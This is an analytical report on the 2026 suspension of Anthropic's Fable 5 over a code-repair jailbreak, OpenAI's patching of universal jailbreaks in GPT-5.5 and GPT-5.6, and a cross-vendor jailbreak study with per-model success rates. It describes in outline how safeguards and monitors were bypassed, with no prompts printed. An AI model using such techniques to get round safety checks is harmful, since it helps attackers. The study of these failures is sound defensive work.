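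Kahn (2026) noted in his Fortune report, *‘Fix this code’*, that it was unclear why Amazon had decided to test Fable 5 and when it first told Anthropic. The timing matters because a developer can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about. Moussouris's account suggests that Anthropic had the paper before the government acted, since Anthropic had asked for her opinion and neither she nor the company expected an export order.

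The rest happened within about a day. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon called administration officials on the night of Thursday, June 11. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning. Kahn reported that one of the calls was between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and the White House. Amazon declined to discuss the details and said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

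Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, one of them told Axios. A source on Anthropic's side said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. Anthropic could hardly have patched the model in that time, since even Sangfor's largely automated system needs most of a day.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred the company from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which was based on a copy seen by Bloomberg. He relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.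 Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the government had not used these powers in this way before.

The order was a targeted restriction that cut off foreigners and left the model available to Americans. It also covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees, because US export law counts giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even inside the country. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed controls to establish who their users were.

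Access to Fable 5 ended a little over four and a half hours after Anthropic received the order. A software developer's script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute got a reply at 9:57 p.m. Eastern time and an error message at 9:59 (Willison, 2026). The message included an instruction to switch to Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout, as did all of Anthropic's other models.

### The return in stages

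Anthropic's technical staff then went to Washington. Willison, summarising Axios's reporting, wrote that the heads of its red team and its safeguards were due to meet the Commerce Department on June 15. Mythos 5 came back first, after the government approved its use by a set of US organisations on June 26. Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
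|---|---|---|
| June 9 to the evening of June 12 | Everyone | Glasswing partners |
| Night of June 12 to June 26 | Nobody | Nobody |
| June 26 to June 30 | Nobody | Approved US organisations |
| From July 1 | Everyone on Anthropic's own services, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow | Approved US organisations, with talks on wider access |

Anthropic gave no date for the cloud platforms, only a promise to restore access as quickly as possible.

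The version with fewer safeguards returned first, perhaps because the government cared mainly about who could use the model. It could approve a short list of organisations, which it could not do for the general public. Lutnick's statement on June 30 fits this reading. As quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he based the decision on an evaluation of the models' "diversion risks", an export control term for the danger that a product reaches people who were not meant to have it.

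Anthropic had to accept conditions. In a letter seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models and to report malicious activity. The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic had also committed to detecting and addressing security risks proactively. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

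Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks quickly. The earlier access lets government testers check each new safeguard independently. If this arrangement had been in place in June, officials might have had Anthropic's assessment of the technique before Amazon's call, though they might not have believed it.

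### Why the government acted

Lutnick gave no reason in the June 12 letter. The government's thinking is known only from officials, most of them unnamed, who did not all give the same reason.

Officials' concerns were partly about the model itself. According to CyberScoop, they reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak Fable 5, foreign adversaries could too. An official told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Kahn wrote that Mythos could find several vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help, and that it was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks that the UK AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability.

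Officials also accused Anthropic of failing to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access "rather than dismissing [it] as isolated".

Anthropic's side disputes that account. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times before the launch and heard no objection. Dawn's source said that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. It isn't clear whether the government approved the release or only didn't object, but Anthropic did name the US government among the groups that had tested the safeguards in the weeks before launch.

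In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, officially explained the order on the record while answering questions in Congress. He said that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that this work was done elsewhere in the department and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and said that no such review was required.

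His answer does not explain how CAISI's assessment could have supported the order if its researchers already thought the original safeguards were strong. According to Anthropic, they tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". They may have reached that view only after June 12, and the description is Anthropic's, not CAISI's.

Officials had a better argument for the order than the ones they made in public. On Thursday night they learned that a large and technically competent company had got around the safeguards of the most capable hacking model in general use. They could not know by Friday how far the technique went. If it had opened up everything that Mythos can do, each day of delay might have done irreversible harm, whereas Anthropic could restore a suspended model. This is a reasonable argument for suspending the model for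 a few days while experts examined the report, but it supports an 18-day suspension less well because the technique was simple enough to examine quickly.

### The case against the withdrawal

Anthropic complied with the directive and objected to it on the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. It had reviewed a report it believed to be the source, and described the flaws in the demonstration it had seen as minor, relatively simple and already known. It argued that no developer could release a new model if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

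The argument about a general standard assumes that the standard would apply to all models. Officials could reply that they would apply it only to models at the level of Mythos, as one of them in effect told Axios. This would spare most of the industry for a while, but the most capable models would have to meet a requirement that nobody knows how to satisfy, since even the best safeguards have narrow jailbreaks.

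Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that there had been a bypass. She founded the security company Luta Security, created Microsoft's first bug bounty and sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. She argued that defenders need a model that can repair the flaws in a file, explain why the repair matters and write tests to confirm that it works. The researchers had asked for defensive work and received it. She wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix this behaviour, and that trying to would only weaken the model for defenders.

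She told The Atlantic, in a passage Willison quotes, that Anthropic was not paying her. But Anthropic chose her and gave her the paper, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. Her description of the experiment is valuable, but nobody can check it without the paper.

Kahn pointed out the obvious difficulty with her position, which is that a request to repair code is defensive only if a defender sends it. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker can submit someone else's code for repair and learn where that code is weak.

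Anthropic's published scheme classes repairing simple or known flaws as benign, and finding flaws that other tools can find as low-risk. Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained fits one of these descriptions. Exploit development, however, is classed as high-risk, and Anthropic intends to block it. A script that tests a repair often works by triggering the original flaw, so the same few lines can serve as a test or as an exploit. Anthropic called everything in the report routine defensive work. Under its own scheme, that seems right for the repairs and debatable for the one demonstration.

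Many other security professionals opposed the order. By June 15, about 100 of them, including employees of Google, Nvidia and Adobe, had signed an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook. They wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 can review code in much the same way. According to Moussouris, her colleagues had not read Amazon's paper, so the letter is good evidence of how security workers already use other models but can't confirm Amazon's findings.

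The administration's political conflict with Anthropic makes the officials' unpublished evaluation harder to trust, though it doesn't show that they were wrong about the risk. The Pentagon had earlier designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. An unnamed source told Axios that the choice of Moussouris, whom the administration considered a "radical Democrat", had made matters worse. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some AI models may need export restrictions, told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised the question of whether security was the real motive.

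### The same tasks on other models

Anthropic tried to settle the technical question by giving other models the tasks from the Amazon report. For finding the vulnerabilities, it said that many less capable models could identify the same ones as Fable 5, and named Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. For the single exploit demonstration, it listed eight models and said that every one it had tested could produce the same result:

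- Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, and Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8
- OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5
- Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7

Haiku 4.5 is the most striking entry because it is a much smaller model than Fable 5. But Anthropic named it only for the demonstration, not for finding the flaws. Writing code to trigger a flaw is easier when someone has already pointed it out, so Haiku's result doesn't show that it could have done both.

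Anthropic ran these tests on its own product during a dispute about it. Its announcement did not include success rates, the number of attempts or the prompts, all of which affect how much the comparison shows. A model that finds a flaw once in 50 attempts "could" find it, but it is much less useful than one that finds it every time. The open letter supports the general claim, and Moussouris wrote that other frontier models would find the same bugs. An independent laboratory with access to the report could check the details fairly easily.

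Even if the results are accurate, they don't show whether the same technique would have got Fable 5 to find difficult flaws in unfamiliar code, the kind that only a Mythos-class model can find. Amazon's researchers used publicly known flaws and flaws they had planted themselves. If every model from Haiku 4.5 upwards can demonstrate the exploit, the task is too easy to separate strong models from weak ones. Anthropic said that the technique had not exposed any Mythos-class capability, but that would be true whether testers had tried and failed to expose one or the report contained nothing difficult enough to reveal it.

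Anthropic wants to let Fable 5 fix easy flaws but stop it from finding very hard ones. A request to repair a file looks the same in both cases, so the classifier would have to judge the difficulty from the code or from the model's answer.

For the tasks in the report, the withdrawal removed very little risk. An attacker who wanted help with such tasks on June 13 could use Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's error message recommended, or a competitor's model. The order covered only Anthropic's two newest models, not GPT-5.5, and it could not restrict a Chinese model run outside the United States.

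The withdrawal did remove the risk from jailbreaks of Fable 5 that nobody had reported. The UK institute's early progress suggests that a universal jailbreak was possible, and a person who found one would have gained abilities that no other public model offered. The benefit of removing this risk depends on how likely such a discovery was within 18 days and whether Anthropic's monitoring would have caught it. But the same risk existed on June 9 and again on July 1. It can justify never releasing the model, or holding it back until the safeguards improve, but it has little to do with Amazon's report.

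### The replacement classifier

Anthropic worked with the government while training the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

That last qualification matters because attackers can retry. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The true rate is lower than 1%, and Anthropic's monitoring might detect 100 attempts, but the patch still relies partly on the answers that get through being harmless.

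Requests that the patch blocks go to Opus 4.8, which could do the same tasks in Anthropic's own tests. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may refuse, but if it answers, the user gets the same help as before. For the tasks that Amazon tried, the patch therefore does little to reduce what an attacker can do. It is useful mainly if the same wording would otherwise have led Fable 5 to flaws that Opus 4.8 can't find, and the published tests don't show whether it would have.

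It isn't known how long the patch took to build, because Anthropic did not say when the classifier was ready. The models were offline for 18 days, but much of that time was spent reviewing evidence and negotiating with the government. Anthropic could have trained and installed the patch while Fable 5 stayed in service, which is how it normally updates its classifiers. The shutdown kept users from trying the technique on the model before it was patched, though this would not have been very dangerous if other models could do the same tasks.

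### More false positives, then fewer

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, as one would expect from its account of the safety margin. The technique worked because it looked like repair work, so a classifier that blocks it has to treat some real repair work as suspicious. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* pointed out that users had already found the first version too restrictive.

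Moussouris had predicted that a fix would hinder defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she wrote that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that Fable 5 now passed this work to a weaker model whenever the classifier triggered. She was also concerned that other US developers, to avoid similar treatment, would make their own filters too sensitive. Attackers, meanwhile, could carry on using foreign and open-weight models. She had been too pessimistic about whether the technique could be blocked, since the classifier does block it. She seems to have been right about the effect on defenders, though neither she nor Anthropic gave a figure for the increase in false positives.

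Two months later, Anthropic loosened the restriction. *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced the successor model on September 1, reported that the newest cybersecurity safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect around 60% fewer interventions per session than with the previous safeguards on Fable 5. A larger reduction, 85% for harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, applied to a different classifier.

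Part of the reduction in false positives came from a change in the rules. Anthropic now allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, so requests that used to trigger the classifier now pass. Anthropic also made the classifier better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, but did not say how much each change contributed. It didn't specify whether it was comparing Fable 5.1 with the safeguards from the June launch or with the stricter July version, so the figures can't show whether the side effects of the July patch have gone.

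The rule change also bears on the June dispute, because Anthropic was now offering the public vulnerability discovery in a more capable model, less than three months after the government had the model taken offline over a technique that made it identify vulnerabilities. Anthropic still sends requests for exploit generation, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and scanning compiled programs for flaws to its Opus models. The boundary is now between finding a flaw and exploiting it, which is close to what Moussouris and the signatories wanted. Only the single exploit demonstration in Amazon's report is clearly still restricted.

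### What the outage cost users

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. All of them lost access, including those who had never asked it about security. But the model had been available for only three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on it. Its short time in service made it more like Tay and Galactica than its popularity suggests. Withdrawing it after a year would have done far more damage.

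Anthropic had planned to include Fable 5 in its paid plans at no extra cost from June 9 through June 22, but subscribers lost the last ten of those 14 days to the outage. When the model returned, the company included it through July 7 for up to half of each subscriber's weekly usage limit, and planned to charge for it separately after that.

The withdrawal was more abrupt for developers than a blocked request because there was no automatic fallback. A program that called Fable 5 by name got an error message until somebody changed it. Developers also had little notice. Willison had seen Anthropic's statement by 9:01 p.m., about an hour before his access ended, when a customer in Europe would have been asleep. Opus 4.8 could do much of the same work, but it was weaker on long and complex tasks, where Fable 5 had its largest lead.

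The defenders in Project Glasswing lost access to Mythos 5, the version meant for securing critical software. Approved US organisations got it back after two weeks, but the others went without it for longer. On September 1, Anthropic was still offering the next version, Mythos 5.1, only to a set of US organisations while it discussed access for other countries with the government.

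## GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6: patched without withdrawal

In April 2026, weeks before the US government acted against Fable 5, the UK AI Security Institute broke the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak was far broader than the technique Amazon later reported in Fable 5. OpenAI changed its safeguards and kept the model in service. The institute also broke GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing before launch, and OpenAI took the same approach.

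### A routine worked out on biology

OpenAI and the institute had been working this way for a year. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the institute began looking for universal jailbreaks in the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, in May 2025. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked it again. The two teams met about once a week until the products came out that summer.

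The testers had help that no real attacker gets. They could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and the company's internal policy on biological misuse. They could also switch off some safeguards to examine the others separately, and OpenAI disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts.

The institute's work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed parts of the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained some classifiers. It then tested its monitors against the universal jailbreaks the institute had found. Some of the flaws allowed harmful content to enter or leave the system without triggering moderation in certain configurations. Retraining the classifiers could not fix these flaws because the classifiers never received the text.

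By the end, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Finding a universal attack now took sophisticated techniques and set off a large number of moderation flags along the way, so OpenAI would probably have noticed a real attacker and banned the account. This is more useful to know than a blocking rate, because it describes how hard the next jailbreak is to find. (The description of the institute's view is OpenAI's.)

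According to the same account, the US testing body CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent. This worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the agent's computer session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. This is a rare figure for the speed of a repair, but the flaws were partly ordinary software bugs, so it is a poor guide to how long it takes to retrain a classifier.

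### Six hours on GPT-5.5

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the model's safeguards the company's strongest to date. The institute's experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak drew out prohibited content on every malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI had provided for the test.

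The jailbreak also worked in agentic settings, where the model uses tools and works through a task in many steps. OpenAI relies on attackers with narrow jailbreaks needing a new one for each step, but an attacker with this jailbreak would not.

OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The institute could not verify how well the final configuration worked because of what The Decoder called a configuration issue in the deployed version. The patch may have worked, but the institute's test showed only that the old safeguards failed, so outsiders had to trust that the new ones were effective.

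Six hours is also a rough measure, because it comes from one expert team working on one set of requests. Most attackers are less skilled, but there are many more of them and they have no deadline. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart, one of which took the institute's experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other for certain kinds of malicious request. So a developer can make universal jailbreaks much harder to find, even if nobody knows how to rule them out.

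OpenAI also offered money for such reports. The blogger thezvi quoted the company's announcement in *GPT 5.5*. It described a bounty programme for universal jailbreaks, open to researchers who were invited or accepted after applying.

### A preview for about 20 organisations

GPT-5.6 came out in two stages. On June 26, two weeks after the Fable 5 order, OpenAI announced that it was giving the Sol, Terra and Luna models to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with the US government. OpenAI had already shown the models to officials, who asked it to start with a limited preview. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* put the number of government-approved organisations at around 20.

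Officials wanted to identify threats before companies deployed their models widely, according to Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6 as US seeks early access*. OpenAI described the restriction as temporary. The request reportedly arose from cybersecurity concerns similar to those behind the controls on Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*. Also on June 26, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. For a few days, then, both companies' newest models were available only to customers the government had accepted.

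The preview was a targeted restriction that disrupted users little, because GPT-5.5 stayed available and nobody lost a model they already relied on. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026) reported that the safeguards might block or delay partners' legitimate requests while OpenAI refined the safeguards.

General release followed on July 9. OpenAI had judged the safeguards sufficient "for the preview period" in its preview documentation, and thirteen days later it judged them sufficient for everyone. The published figures don't clearly show what had improved. On a deliberately hard set of cybersecurity cases, the monitor caught 81.6% at the preview and 80.6% at the launch, a negligible difference. These cases don't specifically test jailbreaks, so OpenAI may have patched several attacks without changing the result. The July system card added a description of testing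 by outsiders.

### Reproduce, mitigate, retest

When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI first reproduces it, then changes the safeguards and tests the attack again. Before the launch of GPT-5.6, the attacks came from automated search, private testing companies, the UK institute and OpenAI's own staff.

The automated search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor, or about a month on a thousand of them. OpenAI used several methods, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The company looked only for universal jailbreaks. It expects that some exist for any model, and says it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find.

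Four private organisations began testing on June 3 and continued for more than a month. Like the institute in 2025, they could read the safety monitor's reasoning. They could also see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt, and so which layer had caught it. OpenAI provisionally counted an attack as universal if it produced prohibited output on several different test requests. It then ran the attack on longer benchmarks of hacking tasks, because it most wants to block jailbreaks that keep working throughout a long task.

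OpenAI reports that it mitigated everything the private testers found before the launch. It is more cautious about the jailbreaks the UK institute reported, saying only that it "has worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks". The difference in wording may be accidental, but taken literally, it leaves open whether all of those jailbreaks had stopped working by July 9.

### What 83.0%, 10.0% and 0% measure

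OpenAI published success rates for the best universal jailbreak from its automated search. It ran the jailbreak on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, and counted how many tasks an attacker could complete with GPT-5.6 Sol over hundreds of tool calls.

| Jailbreak | State of the safeguards | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Blocking switched off | 83.6% |
| Best attack from the automated search | Blocking switched off | 83.0% |
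| The same attack | Blocking on, before the extra mitigations | 10.0% |
| The same attack | Blocking on, after the extra mitigations | 0% |

The patch cut the attack's success rate from 10% to zero; the safeguards OpenAI already had stopped most of the attack. The 83.0% figure comes from a test in which the safeguards were not blocking anything. OpenAI ran it to find out whether the jailbreak makes the model worse at hacking, as clumsy disguises often do. The jailbreak made little difference, since the model completed 83.6% of the tasks without it.

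The 10.0% success rate on these long tasks is compatible with an attack that nearly always works on a short one. Suppose that a task takes 100 tool calls, that a single block ends it, and that each call has the same independent chance of getting through. To complete 10.0% of tasks instead of 83.0%, the attack would have to get about 98% of its calls through, because $0.979^{100} \approx 0.12$ and $10.0/83.0 \approx 0.12$. These assumptions probably don't hold exactly, because a model may recover from a blocked call and blocks may be concentrated in certain tasks.

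The 0% is good news about the attack that OpenAI patched, and almost no news about other attacks. Let $s(a)$ be the success rate of attack $a$ against the patched safeguards, and $A$ the set of all attacks that somebody might try. A developer would like to know the worst case, $\max_{a \in A} s(a)$. Testing the known attack $a_0$ shows only that

$$\max_{a \in A} s(a) \ge s(a_0) = 0,$$

which was true before anyone ran the test. OpenAI also chose its mitigations with this attack in front of it, so the test resembles an exam in which the student has seen the question. Some of the filters in Peng and colleagues' experiment did much worse once the attacks were altered.

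A more informative test would repeat the whole search against the patched system and report the best attack found the second time. If another 700,000 hours produced nothing that completed more than a few tasks, that would be some evidence that the patched system resists the attacks such a search can discover. It would be weaker evidence that the system resists human attackers. OpenAI brought in human testers because they might try creative techniques that an automated system would not anticipate.

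### The institute's rounds

The UK institute tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds, and OpenAI changed the system after each set of findings. In every round up to the launch, the institute found universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity, often within hours. Some of them kept working throughout long tasks that involved finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. They also did not appear to reduce the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks.

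OpenAI did not report the number of rounds, the jailbreaks' success rate, or whether they took longer to find as the safeguards improved. The time needed to find them would be the most useful figure. If the institute's search time rose from, say, two hours in the first round to 40 in the last, the patches were making jailbreaks harder to find, even though they never eliminated them. If it stayed flat, OpenAI was blocking individual attacks without making new ones harder to find. The institute expected further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks, which fits the second possibility somewhat better but doesn't rule out the first.

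Experts were still finding universal attacks in cybersecurity within hours, which is also discouraging because such attacks had become difficult and conspicuous by the end of the 2025 biology tests. This may be partly because of where OpenAI draws the line. It lets the public use GPT-5.6 for debugging and for looking for flaws in code under a person's direction, but it prohibits long autonomous vulnerability research and chained attacks on other people's live systems. Individual steps can look identical on both sides of that line, so a monitor has to judge scale and purpose, which is harder than recognising a dangerous subject.

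As in the earlier tests, the institute had privileged access. It knew the exact wording of the policy and saw the classifiers' labels and the monitor's reasoning. An outsider would normally need longer to develop a jailbreak, and would also have to avoid OpenAI's account monitoring, which looks for patterns across conversations. Developing a jailbreak usually takes many failed attempts, any of which the monitoring could detect.

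Outside testers can therefore answer at least three questions about a patch: whether the reported attack still works, whether close variants do, and how long an expert needs to find a new one. The institute could not assess GPT-5.5's final safeguards because of the configuration problem. For GPT-5.6, the later rounds gave a partial, unfavourable answer to the third question. The public has only OpenAI's word on whether the reported attack still works. To its credit, OpenAI published the institute's findings in its own launch document, though few readers would have noticed if it had left them out.

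Testers also need to examine the system that people use. A test endpoint can differ from the public product, which comes in several versions. A developer who wants outsiders to confirm a patch would have to give them the final configuration and enough time to attack it before the next change.

### Stricter safeguards at launch, then new versions

OpenAI started with deliberately strict settings. It said that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of its previous models. That figure measures only the volume blocked, which includes many requests from honest users, so it can't be used to calculate a false positive rate. OpenAI acknowledged the inconvenience and let users of ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex retry a prompt on a less capable model. Anthropic's fallback to Opus 4.8 serves the same purpose but happens automatically.

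The strictness comes mainly from the layers around the model. Without them, Sol resisted OpenAI's simulated jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 had. In biology, the model itself was less strict than GPT-5.5. It answered 98.9% of harmless test questions without an unnecessary refusal, up from 91.7%, while its score on the most dangerous requests fell from 95.8% to 94.3%. A patch to the surrounding classifiers is quick to deploy, but it gives no protection when someone runs the model without them.

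OpenAI promised to continue automated testing after the launch. On August 3 it added results from GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models through repeated play against them. GPT-Red is strongest at prompt injection, so it tests that related problem more than the universal jailbreaks the institute found.

Three days later, the company put new versions of Sol and Luna into ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) states that it gave them the same safeguards as the July models. The July versions stayed in use in Codex and ChatGPT Work, so OpenAI now had two versions of Sol to protect. If someone found a new jailbreak in one, staff would have to test it on the other, and a fix to one version's activation classifiers might not work for the other.

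The August models also scored about the same as their recent predecessors on OpenAI's jailbreak test. That test runs the model without the monitors, so it can't show whether the July patches still held.

OpenAI offered its more permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, only to vetted defenders. The model was trained to refuse less on advanced security work, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* (2026), which also reported the access limits.

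### Why these jailbreaks led to patches

OpenAI gave three reasons for releasing GPT-5.6 to the public despite expecting more jailbreaks. It had found no sign that the model could carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target without human help. It argued that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and that its other safeguards could interrupt that chain if one failed. It also thought broad access would help defenders more than attackers, because the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks.

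These reasons are weaker for poorly defended targets. In the institute's capability tests, Sol completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security, once it had a foothold and instructions to proceed. OpenAI lists indiscriminate attacks on such targets among the harms its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak that preserves the model's abilities would make this capability available to attackers, and protection would then depend on OpenAI detecting the account or patching the jailbreak in time.

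An unnamed government official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach the level of Mythos. The institute's April results don't support this claim for GPT-5.5. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos in the institute's cyber attack tests, and that neither model completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system. The tests used an earlier version, Mythos Preview, so they don't show how GPT-5.5 compared with Mythos 5. The government did intervene with GPT-5.6, but it asked for a restricted release before the public had the model, so it never had to decide whether to take the model away from millions of users.

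The UK institute was working with OpenAI and sent its findings to people who could repair the safeguards. Amazon's findings reached officials who could not repair them but could issue an order. This difference probably mattered a good deal, because a developer who hears first can bring a patch, or at least an assessment, to any later meeting. The administration's quarrel with Anthropic may have mattered too, though nobody has shown that it decided the outcome.

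Timing helps explain why OpenAI patched GPT-5.6 without withdrawing it, but it explains the same choice for GPT-5.5 less well. OpenAI could work on the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks before general release, when a delay had little effect on users. GPT-5.5 stayed in public use even though the institute had been unable to confirm that the final safeguards worked.

The breadth of the jailbreak can't have decided whether a model was patched or withdrawn, and the best evidence is the history of Fable 5. As the think tank CNAS (2026) pointed out, Anthropic had reported in the model's documentation that the UK institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long agentic tasks within days. Anthropic released Fable 5 with that finding on record. The government ordered the restriction three days later, after a report of a technique that involved asking the model to repair code.

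## One jailbreak across many vendors' models

On September 9, 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, who works at the AI safety non-profit MATS Research, discovered that a prompt he had written for another project could, with small changes, act as a universal jailbreak. He needed two to three hours to get it working reliably on one model. Within about three days he had confirmed that it worked on three of the four leading models of the time, without adapting it to any of them. A patch from one company would not have protected the others' models.

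Barton-Cooper had planned to publish the code that contained the original prompt. He dropped the plan, reported the jailbreak to the affected companies, and in 2026 published his test results without the prompt. Other people had already documented every technique in the prompt. Although the companies had years to prepare for most of these techniques separately, many models still failed when one prompt combined them.

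### The test on 23 models

Barton-Cooper tested 23 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Moonshot AI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, the developer of Grok) and Z.ai. He did not test OpenAI's models. He used ClearHarm, a set of 179 requests for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. He gave each model every request both on its own and inside the jailbreak. Where he could, he tested models with step-by-step reasoning set to high and also with it off or at its minimum.

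Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing they were, and only a 1 counted as a success. Because partial help counted as a failure, the results may understate how much help the jailbreak obtained. About 1% of the recorded successes were borderline cases that the grader got wrong.

| Model | Success rate, reasoning off or minimal | Success rate, reasoning high |
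|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.5% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.4% | 21.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.1% | 25.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99.4% | 23.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | 11.2% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0% | 0.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.4% | no reasoning mode |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 0.6% | 0% |
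| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 13.4% | 0% |

An answer can get a perfect grade even if its instructions would not work. A biologist at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, read some of the biology answers from Gemini and Grok and found that the technical instructions were sometimes incomplete or scientifically wrong. The biologist still judged that the models had given extensive, actionable detail on particularly dangerous subjects.

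The contrast is sharpest among the Claude models, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with every request and the three newer models complied with none. The jailbreak made Opus 4.6 less compliant, since the model answered 15 of the requests when they came without it, nearly all on the grounds that the information was public. Opus and the newer Sonnet returned empty responses to about half of the requests, which suggests that a separate classifier had blocked them. Haiku never returned an empty response and still gave no harmful answers, so its training alone may have been enough.

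Google's models resisted the jailbreak better with each generation, but unevenly across subjects. With reasoning off, Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with 26 of the 29 cybersecurity requests but only 35 of the other 150. Reasoning helped the newer Gemini models refuse, but not Gemini 2.5 Pro, which seemed to accept the jailbreak at once and use the extra reasoning to write a more detailed answer.

Meta's two models differ almost as much as the old and new Claude models. The open-weight Llama 4 Maverick complied with nearly everything. Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta hosts, blocked 114 of the 179 jailbreak requests with reasoning off and all 179 with it on. The jailbreak's one recorded success against Muse Spark was probably a grading error. The difference between the two settings suggests Meta also monitors the model's reasoning, although Meta hasn't confirmed this.

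### Why a lower success rate is not proof of a patch

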